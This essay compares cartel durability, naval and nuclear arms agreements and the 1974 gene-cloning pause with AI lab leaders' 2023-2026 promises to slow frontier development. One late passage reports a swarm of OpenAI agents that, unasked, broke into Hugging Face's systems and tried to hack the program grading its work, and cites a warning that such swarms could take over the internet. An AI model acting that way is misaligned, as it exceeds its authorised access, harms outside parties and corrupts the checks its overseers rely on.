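Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed several large samples of cartels from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The average lifetime ranges from 3.7 to 10 years across samples and is typically about five. Many cartels collapse within a year, many others last five to ten years, and some last for decades. In the nineteen industries with good case studies, the median cartel lasted six years. The diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown, while three early oil cartels each lasted three years or less.

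*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Of those that survived beyond five years, a third survived beyond ten, so about one in five broke up each year. New firms leave their industries at only a slightly lower rate. About 61 per cent of firms that entered an American industry between the 1960s and the early 1980s left it within five years.

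Several of the samples in the 2006 review consist of legal cartels, but the authorities had caught all 81 cartels in the 2010 study. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most estimates put the share that authorities uncover at between 10 and 33 per cent. The missing cartels could bias the 2010 average either way. Authorities rarely prosecute cartels that fall apart after a few months, so the sample contains too few early failures. But it leaves out cartels that nobody discovered, some of which may have lasted longest. Antitrust action also ended almost 80 per cent of the cartels in the sample, and some of those would otherwise have continued.

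A cartel agreement can also stay formally in force without changing what firms do. A British government survey found that firms in some industries never carried out their agreements, or did so only in part.

For AI, the more serious gap is that nobody counts the proposals that never became cartels. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow 2015) reports only the cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted, more than 500 between 1961 and 2013. Firms presumably also start cartels where they expect them to work. Five to eight years is therefore a fair guess at how long an agreement lasts once it is running, but a poor guide to whether AI labs could start one.

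### Why cartels broke up

In the case studies, secret cheating ended only three of the fifty cartels. New competitors were the main cause of collapse in just over a third, and disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter. War and legal action ended roughly another quarter. In the larger samples that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, cheating or disagreement caused between 24 and 59 per cent of collapses, but those figures combine the two.

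New competitors can break up a cartel quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the members of the vitamin B6 cartel gave up in 1994. Disputes between members can also end a cartel suddenly. In February 2005 the members of a wax cartel met in a Hamburg hotel and failed to agree on prices. The following month Shell, a member, asked the European Commission for leniency.

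Cheating was common, but many cartels continued for years despite it. Levenstein and Suslow estimated how several practices affected the risk that their 81 cartels would collapse from within, which includes a member reporting the others in return for leniency.

| Practice | Share of cartels | Risk of collapse from within |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data on members' sales, output or prices | 80% | No significant effect |
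| Assigning territories or customers to each member | 80% | No significant effect |
| Agreeing in advance how to compensate members who sell too little | 33% | Lower |
| Using a trade association to run the agreement | 31% | Lower |
| Retaliating against members who cheated | 19% | Higher |

Monitoring may still be useful despite the result in the first row. Four in five cartels gathered data, and the others probably went without it because of particular features of their markets. The last row may show a symptom of conflict rather than a cause, since members often retaliated when they already disagreed about the terms.

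The compensation schemes cancelled the gain from cheating. In the vitamin A cartel, a member that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from members that had sold too little. Suppose the cartel price is 10 euros a kilo and production costs 6. A firm that sells 20 extra kilos makes a profit of 80 euros. If it then has to buy 20 kilos from another member at 10 euros instead of making them for 6, it loses that 80 euros. The scheme works the same way whether the firm cheated or had an unexpectedly good year, so nobody has to prove guilt.

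All 81 cartels met face to face, although their members could have telephoned or written. This is consistent with the experiments on talking, but it means there are no cartels without such meetings to compare them with.

In the experiments, small groups of students kept agreements better than large ones, but the number of members in a cartel, which ranged from 2 to 35, made no significant difference to the risk of collapse. This may be partly because many of the large cartels relied on trade associations. The risk of collapse was significantly higher when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. The theory of repeated games predicts this, because a firm that may not survive the year cares little about future profits. A lab that is running out of money would similarly raise the risk that an agreement between AI labs collapses.

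### Judge Gary's dinners

Elbert Gary, the chairman of US Steel, tried to keep steel firms cooperating with little more than talk. Until 1904, some of US Steel's subsidiaries belonged to pools, whose members posted bonds and forfeited them if they broke their agreed prices or quotas. Gary ordered the subsidiaries out of the pools to comply with antitrust law, and looked for a legal alternative. *The Gary Dinners and the Meaning of Concerted Action* (Page 2009) uses the court record to reconstruct what followed.

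On 20 November 1907, during a financial panic, Gary invited the heads of companies that made 90 per cent of American iron and steel to dinner at the Waldorf Astoria in New York. He urged them to stay calm and keep prices steady, and told them every company remained free to do as it pleased. The guests set up a committee for each type of product, where each company stated the price it intended to charge. The prices were usually the same.

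Everyone involved insisted that nobody had promised anything. Samuel Benner, who worked for a US Steel subsidiary, testified that the manufacturers left with a general understanding, each relying on the others. He said this reliance was "mostly hope" when a lawyer asked whether much of it was faith.

The steelmakers' understanding worked for a few months. The prices of several finished products held up in the first half of 1908, even as pig iron got cheaper. By the middle of the year, smaller producers were undercutting the big ones, which met and lowered their prices together. On 18 February 1909, Gary announced that US Steel would stop sharing information and compete alone. He complained that many small manufacturers wanted to keep their mills full at any price, and that only his company was actually selling at its advertised prices. Prices then fell, and most of the new orders went to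 US Steel. The first round of dinners had lasted fifteen months, and the historian Gabriel Kolko thought the understanding was at most nominal for the last eight.

In October 1909, the steelmakers held another dinner, where they gave Gary a loving cup to thank him for his leadership. The committees started meeting again, and US Steel's largest subsidiary raised several prices to about where they had been before the break. Government lawyers later argued that US Steel had competed with its rivals to discourage them from straying so far again.

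By January 1911, demand had fallen to half of the industry's capacity. Gary told his dinner guests that a man whose honour was at stake had an obligation "more binding on him than any written or verbal contract". But in May, Republic Steel cut its price for steel bars. Its president told the other companies about the cut, saying he was morally obliged to do so, and US Steel's subsidiaries then lowered their own prices. In October, the federal government sued to break up US Steel, and the dinners ended.

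The steelmakers said they felt bound by their own word, much the same motive that Vanberg found among students in Jena. This feeling seems to have had the most effect on large companies, which had the most to lose from a price war, and the least on small ones with idle mills. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux, whom Page cites, argued that the dinners worked better than formal pools because US Steel could punish cheats by cutting its own prices. In 1909 the talks resumed after rivals had lost business to US Steel, which supports her argument, though the recovery from the panic may also have helped.

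### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners relied less on honour. Their trade association, the Sugar Institute, operated from the late 1920s until 1936 and met every week. Genesove and Mullin (*Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, 2001) used detailed notes of those meetings to work out what the refiners talked about.

The Institute's members agreed to sell on the same terms, without fixing prices or output. This made price cuts harder to hide. If one refiner offered free storage and another offered longer credit, neither could easily tell whether the other was underselling it, even if their list prices were identical.

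In a separate study of how the refiners shared information, Genesove and Mullin point out that each firm still gained from undercutting the others if it went undetected. Members found new ways to cheat that the rules did not cover, and they used the weekly meetings to close the gaps. They also adjusted the rules when demand changed. A refiner planning something unusual could explain it to the others so that they would not mistake it for cheating.

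Members also used the meetings to deal with accusations of cheating. Genesove and Mullin describe the Institute as "a court in which an accused firm might prove its innocence", with facts or arguments. In the best-known theory of cartels, which Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, firms cannot see one another's sales, so they respond to any unexpected fall in prices with a price war, even if nobody has cheated. The refiners avoided such wars by finding out what had happened.

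When they did find a violation outside the South, they either ignored it or did the same thing themselves, without returning to all-out competition. Bromine producers settled violations of their agreement by negotiation, usually with a payment from one firm to another. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that successful cartels would rather invest in monitoring their members than fight price wars. So the grim trigger is useful for calculating when cooperation is possible, but it doesn't describe well how these firms behaved.

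The refiners could be lenient because most violations were small. A refiner that offered a secret discount might win some customers for a while, but it could not put the others out of business.

### Threats, promises and second conversations

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested which kinds of message help people collude. In their experimental game, players can sustain cooperation only if they share an understanding that they will punish anyone who cheats. Credible threats to punish cheating, meaning threats the sender would have reason to carry out, helped most. Promises to collude helped less.

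The players needed to be able to say in their own words what they would do if the other player cheated. When they could send only simple messages that could not express this, cooperation rose at first and then quickly collapsed. In a free chat, cooperation declined at first but later recovered. Even when a limited set of messages included threats of punishment, players did not make credible ones.

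Some players could also talk again after seeing what the others had done. Standard theory suggests this should make cooperation harder. Suppose lab B has raced in the two-lab game, and lab A is supposed to punish it by racing too. During the punishment each lab earns 1 point a round, but both would earn 3 if they agreed to hold back again. Lab A therefore gains by forgiving, and if lab B expects that, the threat of punishment does not deter it from racing.

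Cooper and Kühn found that players colluded more when they could renegotiate. In the Brown University experiment, by contrast, some players seem to have cheated because they knew another chat was coming. Perhaps Cooper and Kühn's players used the second conversation to tell cheats off, which costs the victim no money and is unpleasant for the cheat. Follow-up meetings may therefore help only if participants use them to confront whoever broke the agreement, as the sugar refiners did.

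The obvious way for an AI lab to enforce a limit is to threaten to return to full speed if another lab exceeds it. This threat is more credible from a lab that mainly fears falling behind than from one that mainly fears disaster, because the second lab would have to do what it considers most dangerous. US Steel did not have this problem, because a price war cost it money but did not risk a disaster.

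### How AI labs differ from cartels

A successful cartel raises its members' profits from the start. American prices for graphite electrodes, which steel mills use to melt scrap, rose by more than half while a cartel controlled them from 1992 to 1997. Each member can see the benefit in its own accounts and compare it with what it would gain by cheating. A lab that slows down gives up revenue in return for a lower risk of disaster, which doesn't appear in its accounts. Spending less on computing would make up for some of the loss, but the lab's investors and managers would still see less benefit from restraint than a cartel's members do.

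The gains from cheating also differ. A vitamin producer that sold more than its agreed share could compensate the others by buying from them the next year, but a lab that has learned how to build a better model cannot give the knowledge back. And a lab with a big enough lead might escape punishment. When war stopped German bromine producers from exporting, the American company Dow saw that they could no longer punish it and began selling in the regions their agreement had reserved for them.

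Firms can still reach agreements when prizes are large and infrequent. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment rigged bids for switchgear with a simple rota, because customers ordered it often and in small amounts. A single order for a turbine generator could make up a year's sales, so the firms had to discuss those orders regularly. Large training runs are more like turbine generator orders, which suggests that labs would need to discuss each one rather than rely on a general formula.

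Rapid change can also make agreements harder to keep. In a study of British industries, the economist George Symeonidis found that collusion was most likely in markets that grew moderately. Fast growth creates uncertainty and attracts newcomers. In another sample, technological change helped end only four of 54 international cartels, but probably few of those industries changed as quickly as AI.

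Cartel members could also check on one another more easily than AI developers can. The Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche monitored the only Japanese member of the vitamin B2 cartel by reading Japan's export statistics. Makers of insulated pipes had auditors certify their annual sales and exchanged the certificates. Outsiders have no comparable figures for training runs, and customers usually see a new model only when it is finished.

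European cardboard manufacturers reported their orders, production and sales to Fides, a company in Zurich, which sent back only the combined figures. Labs could adapt this method, but combined figures would not identify a lab that was cheating, so the intermediary would also have to report which labs had kept to the agreed limit.

Most modern cartels met in secret because exposure would have ended them, whereas lab leaders have mostly spoken in public. The Gary dinners were an exception, since Gary described them to the US Attorney General within three months of the first and the trade press reported what he said. Publicity may help labs more than it helped cartels, because employees and members of the public who want AI to slow down have reason to watch for breaches, whereas customers had reason to want a price agreement to fail. But public statements are poorly suited to haggling over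 shares or accusing a rival of cheating, which took up much of the cartels' time. Antitrust law determines how much of that labs may do in private.

Labs may not need an agreement to last as long as a cartel's. Steelmakers wanted high prices indefinitely, but if the aim is to let safety research catch up, even the fifteen months of Gary's first attempt could be valuable. The risk comes when the agreement ends. When Gary gave up in 1909, steel output jumped because the mills were already built. Labs that slow their training but keep building data centres would likewise be able to race faster than before once their agreement failed.

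## What did states and scientists achieve by talking?

Cartel members who broke an agreement mostly risked profits. Governments and scientists have sometimes held back for fear of a war or an epidemic, which is closer to what worries the heads of AI labs. Amodei has compared pacing to Cold War limits on missiles, and the United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI.

Four attempts are especially well documented: the naval treaty of 1922, the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, the missile treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, and the pause in some genetic experiments that began in 1974. They are not a fair sample, because people remember them for what the talks produced. The talks also always coincided with tight budgets, public fear or a new leader, so we can't tell from these cases how much the talking added. But they do show what became of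 promises over months and years, which no laboratory game can.

### Battleships and cruisers

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, hosted nine governments in Washington to discuss naval arms and East Asia. Only the United States, Britain and Japan among them had major navies after the First World War. These three played the decisive roles, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

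The Americans proposed that all three stop building battleships at once. According to a Kansas State University history, this would leave the fleets at about half the size that the General Board, the US Navy's panel of senior advisers, had wanted. The board protested in vain. On 6 February 1922 the three powers, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty that fixed their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Britain and the United States could each keep roughly 500,000 tons, Japan about 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Most of them already had more than this, so they scrapped large numbers of ships, according to a US Navy history.

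Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals, but in return the three powers agreed to freeze their fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific (Article XIX, reproduced in the New Zealand archive Papers Past). The General Board disliked this clause too, because an American fleet needed such bases to operate far from home. Unequal parties can evidently reach a bargain if the weaker one gets something else in place of an equal share.

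The treaty did not provide for inspectors. The signatories told one another about the large ships they were building, and battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

The limits had a weakness. They capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but for cruisers, which are smaller, they capped only the size of each ship, at 10,000 tons, and its guns, at 8 inches. A navy could build as many cruisers as it could afford, and during the 1920s the race shifted to them. A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits and failed, although *Peace and Disarmament* argues that the failure helped prepare the agreements the powers reached in London in 1930. The navies took eight years to close the loophole, whereas sugar refiners who met weekly could close one within days.

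AI labs could make the same mistake by limiting the size of each training run. Like the cruiser rule, such a limit would let a lab do many runs just below it, or use the computing power it saved to improve models after training.

President Herbert Hoover estimated that the London limits had saved the United States a billion dollars, but American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* reports that naval officers in all three countries were outraged, each group believing its own side had given away too much. In 1934 Japan announced that it would not extend the treaties past 1936. It demanded a fleet as large as those of Britain and the United States, and left the next London conference when they refused. *London Naval Treaties* adds that Japan had begun planning the huge Yamato-class battleships. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March 1936, but it was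 powerless without Japan, Germany and Italy.

Article XXIII of the 1922 treaty allowed any one power to end it for all by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, so the limits expired on 31 December 1936, more than thirteen years after they took effect. The notice period at least gave the other navies two years to prepare. The treaty ended because Japan no longer accepted the rank it had agreed to in 1922, not because of secret cheating. The ratio was fixed, so Japan could rise only by leaving. A lab that is catching up might come to see a fixed share of computing power in the same way.

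### Thirty-four months without inspectors

The pause in nuclear testing had much less written agreement behind it. On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says this put Washington under great political pressure. Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a system for detecting tests was feasible. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on a ban, if the Soviet Union did not resume its tests. The Soviet government accepted, and Britain joined them.

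Negotiations were to begin on 31 October, and the Americans tested in Nevada until 30 October to get as much done as possible before the deadline. Both sides tested hard just before they stopped. An AI lab that knows when a slowdown will begin has the same reason to hurry.

The Soviet Union then exploded two more bombs, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower (1958) objected publicly in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. The United States did not test in reply, and the Soviet tests stopped. Under a grim trigger strategy, in which one violation ends cooperation permanently, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

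After that the promises became looser. In August 1959 the Americans and the British extended theirs by two months, to the end of the year. The Soviet government announced that it would not resume testing until somebody else did, and Time magazine pointed out that the United States now had to risk "the propaganda loss of starting first" or let the suspension continue. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, let the American pledge lapse, but no American test followed. The moratorium also survived France, which had promised nothing, exploding its first bomb in February 1960. For its last twenty months, it rested on one conditional Soviet statement and each side's wish to avoid blame for ending it.

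The parties could detect some nuclear tests from a distance. An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect, but a small underground one is hard to tell from an earthquake. By the end of 1959, Eisenhower was accusing the Soviet experts of refusing to seriously consider what seismic instruments could detect. Inspectors could have settled doubtful cases, but the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union feared they would discover how vastly it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. Khrushchev's boast about Soviet missiles had made an honest agreement harder to reach. A lab that has oversold its unreleased models to investors would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

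President John F. Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. On 1 September the Soviet Union began a long series of nuclear tests, despite a personal appeal from Kennedy. It had evidently prepared for them while the talks continued, and the moratorium did not prevent this. The Americans were not ready, but they started their own series two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

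The promise not to test lasted thirty-four months, a long time for one with no signature and no inspectors. Breaking it first had consequences, but neither those nor a recent meeting between the leaders stopped one side from testing once it wanted to badly enough. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. This limited the promise to tests that each could detect from outside the others' borders.

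Restraint by one side alone was less successful. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Federation of American Scientists records that the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 for that reason.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

Of the four cases, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) looks most like a success for direct talks. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, Reykjavik in October 1986, Washington in December 1987, where they signed the treaty, and Moscow in May 1988. *Geneva to Moscow*, a historical study of these meetings, argues that the summits began by establishing personal trust and culminated in the treaty.

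In 1986 negotiations stalled because Gorbachev would cut missiles only if Reagan gave up research on a defence against them, and Reagan refused. Gorbachev wrote to him that the talks would "lead nowhere unless you and I intervene personally", as the New Statesman recounts. At Reykjavik they came close to agreeing on sweeping cuts but parted without a deal. Gorbachev suggested, however, that he might accept a separate agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). *Milestones*, a State Department history, calls the summit a breakthrough.

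*INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (National Security Archive, 2019) includes a February 1987 conversation in which Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told American visitors that the talks had slowed considerably since the Reykjavik summit four months earlier. He accused the Americans of backtracking, doubted that Reagan's last two years would bring progress, and still insisted on settling all the arms issues as a single package. At the end of that month Gorbachev dropped this demand and offered to settle INF separately. Reykjavik had probably made the offer easier to imagine, but Gorbachev decided on it at home, between summits.

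The first two meetings had not convinced Reagan that Soviet aims had changed, either. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses archives and interviews to trace how leaders judged their adversaries. A month after Geneva, Reagan still believed that Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals, and he continued to see the Soviet Union as bent on expansion until mid-1987. Two major reasons he changed his mind were that Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on INF and that the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan began in April 1988. So the two sides negotiated much of the treaty before Reagan trusted Soviet intentions, and his trust grew partly because of the treaty.

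Gorbachev also had his own reasons for signing the INF Treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the treaty "hugely unequal" but say that Soviet leaders thought it served the national interest. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) describes Gorbachev as a dove who behaved like one, and *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) rates Reagan's part as important but smaller than Gorbachev's. If Gorbachev wanted a settlement before he met Reagan, the summits could have helped him show it, but they could not have made him want it. Lab leaders who do not want to slow down would therefore get less from meeting.

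The treaty relied on verification rather than the two men's friendship. In ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, a participant calls its checks the most stringent ever. Each side handed over data and photographs and opened its missile bases to the other's inspectors. Americans also continuously monitored the factory at Votkinsk that had made the SS-20, one of the banned Soviet missiles. By 1 June 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles covered by the treaty.

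The right to inspect lasted thirteen years, until 2001, because experts thought any hidden missiles would be obsolete by then. Kieninger, a historian of the period, recounts that in 2017 Russia began deploying a new cruise missile that broke the treaty, and that the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Gorbachev and George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, had both appealed for the treaty to survive. Even if inspections of the old bases had continued, they might not have found the new missile. But the treaty lasted more than a quarter of a century after Gorbachev and Reagan left office, which goodwill between the two leaders could hardly have achieved by itself.

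### Can leaders read each other's intentions?

*The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (Holmes, 2013) argues that leaders who meet can judge one another's intentions with more certainty than bargaining theory allows, even when they have good reason for distrust. Political scientists have mostly treated summit conversation as cheap talk, since a leader with bad intentions would also act friendly. Holmes argues that the human brain has dedicated mechanisms for inferring another person's intentions from cues such as expression and movement. He bases this partly on mirror neurons, cells that respond both when we act and when we watch somebody else do the same thing. Wong (2016) similarly argues that diplomats pick up intentions in person that impersonal channels lose or distort.

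If Holmes is right, Aumann's objection to promises is weaker, because "we will hold back" would sound different coming from somebody who meant to race. The experiments give this only modest support. The Dutch students judged their partners mainly by noticing who avoided making a promise, and viewers of *Golden Balls* could barely tell who would steal. Heads of government make promises routinely, so they are less likely to reveal their intentions by avoiding one.

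Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue in *The Personal Touch* that leaders treat their impressions of other leaders as credible evidence of sincerity. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938 and came away with the impression of "a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Six months later Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands, which he had assured Chamberlain he did not want.

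President Jimmy Carter met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna in June 1979 and told Congress that they had "developed a better sense of each other". In December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. Carter took it as a betrayal, concluded that the Soviet Union was expansionist and shelved the arms treaty that he and Brezhnev had signed in Vienna. Yarhi-Milo attributes part of the difference between the two men's reactions to Carter's feeling that he and Brezhnev had reached a personal understanding. Rapport can make the reaction to a broken promise more severe, though it may also make promises harder to break.

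People who did not attend the meetings were not reliably better judges of Soviet intentions than those who did. American intelligence agencies inferred these intentions mainly from the number and quality of Soviet weapons, and in the 1980s they overestimated both Soviet strategic forces and defence spending. They dismissed Gorbachev's concessions as tactics and did not revise their view until the middle of 1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned in one estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence, never changed his mind, perhaps because he began with harsher views or had met the Soviet leaders less often.

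Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish who judged correctly, since that would require knowing what Hitler or Gorbachev really intended. Later events fit Reagan's impression better than Chamberlain's or Carter's. But all three men felt that they understood the other leader, so the feeling was no guide to whose judgement was sound. Gorbachev stood out because he followed his words with actions that required sacrifice and were easy for others to see.

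Lab leaders can trust a rival too much or too little. A chief executive who trusts a rival after a friendly meeting may be repeating Chamberlain's mistake with Hitler, while a strategy team that judges the rival only by its chip purchases may not notice that it is ready to stop racing.

### Scientists who paused their own work

The scientists' pause was shorter than any of these agreements between states, and it ended as planned. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. After scientists raised the alarm at a conference in June 1973, the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group of leading researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they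 asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the most dangerous experiments until an international meeting could assess them.

Many scientists protested, but *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a history the National Library of Medicine based on its archives, reports that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. But a biologist who did the experiments in secret would have gained little, because scientific credit comes from publishing. An AI lab, by contrast, can profit from a training run without publishing anything about it.

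About 150 scientists, along with lawyers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause, which had lasted about seven months, with recommended precautions, and research resumed. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces the official guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 to this meeting. The Berg group had also asked the NIH for a standing committee to work on the hazards, so the government, which funded much of the research, took over a job that scientists had begun with a letter.

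This promise was easier to keep than the others. It covered a narrow class of experiments and ended with a meeting that the scientists had already asked for. The scientists who made it were also the ones who would have done the experiments, and they answered to few others. Amodei wants labs to slow down until safety work catches up, which has no set date.

In 1974, commercial money was only beginning to reach gene cloning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one of the experiments that caused the alarm also encouraged entrepreneurs. A biologist who waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a colleague, but only a few had a company to consider. Anyone who stops an AI training run today has to explain the decision to people who have already paid for the data centre.

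## What have the heads of AI labs promised one another, and what followed?

Unlike the biologists of 1974, the heads of the AI labs already had investors and data centres to consider when they began making joint promises. Until 2026 those promises covered testing models and reporting risks, but not the speed of development.

### Promises before 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. No lab paused, and Musk set up a new AI company the same month. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because the labs would not have known what to do with the extra months. He compares studying the dangers of such weak models to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

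In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to let outside experts test their models before release and to share information about risks. Days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research. Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included Elon Musk's xAI and China's Zhipu AI.

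A company that kept the Seoul promise might one day have had to stop. But each company chose its own threshold for stopping, so a lab that worried about its rivals could not tell from the promise when they would stop.

### From Davos to August

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace" so that society could get AI right, and Amodei agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei also said there that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work it out. Few lab heads have claimed so directly that a conversation between two people could be enough, and even Amodei's claim depended on US chip policy.

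A month later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise of its own. Since 2023 its safety policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. Lab A reasons the same way in the prisoner's dilemma.

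In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Felstead (2026) recounts in the legal publication Lawfare that the essay tied a slowdown to systems that could verify what other companies were doing, and that antitrust law might stand in the way. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Altman and Hassabis were at that month's G7 summit with President Trump.

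By mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published his views in detail, all within five weeks, and all three wanted regulation soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Washington intervened twice in those weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models, so the three men were also writing for a government that had begun to act. They differed on the remedy. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Hassabis proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body that would test models before release. Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. Google and OpenAI also signed a letter organised by Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia in support of open models, which are one way for companies outside an agreement to keep up.

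The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Fortune (2026) reported that its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to act. Schulman added that the labs should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

The next day Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. OpenAI was then dealing with a serious incident in which a swarm of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, though nobody had asked them to attack it. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading their work. In response, Altman talked about pausing OpenAI's own training.

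In August OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. Anthropic had said the previous Friday that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Each lab was deciding for itself when to slow down.

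### Nine hours in September

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in early September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay appeared a few days later, on 12 September.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He said that a swarm with the same motives and greater abilities might, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that even one or two extra years before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if the labs used the time for safety research.

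The first of Amodei's three steps was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic did by itself. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would need government support for legal reasons. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Berkowitz reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m., Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed the right way, though "the details need working through". Musk had stayed out of the industry's other calls for a slowdown. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026.

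None of the three replies named a limit, a date or a training run, so nobody could later have shown that anyone who replied had broken a promise. Such detail was probably too much to expect from a few words on social media. The speed of the replies is weak evidence about private preparation, because the four might have been negotiating for weeks, or they might each have decided on the spot that silence would look worse.

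The political reception was mixed. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks. By 16 September the industry was openly divided over a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

### Two announcements on 30 November

The labs then reportedly talked in private about setting up a joint safety body. The next important public statements came on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay and OpenAI answered within hours.

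*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. The law would require labs to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. It would also pace the frontier and limit speed so that AI could not completely take over its own development. Amodei still considered halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

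According to the essay, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model without waiting for anyone else to act. The start moved from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, and will move again if the company has not met its safety standards by then. A short Chinese news report, 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety-related projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

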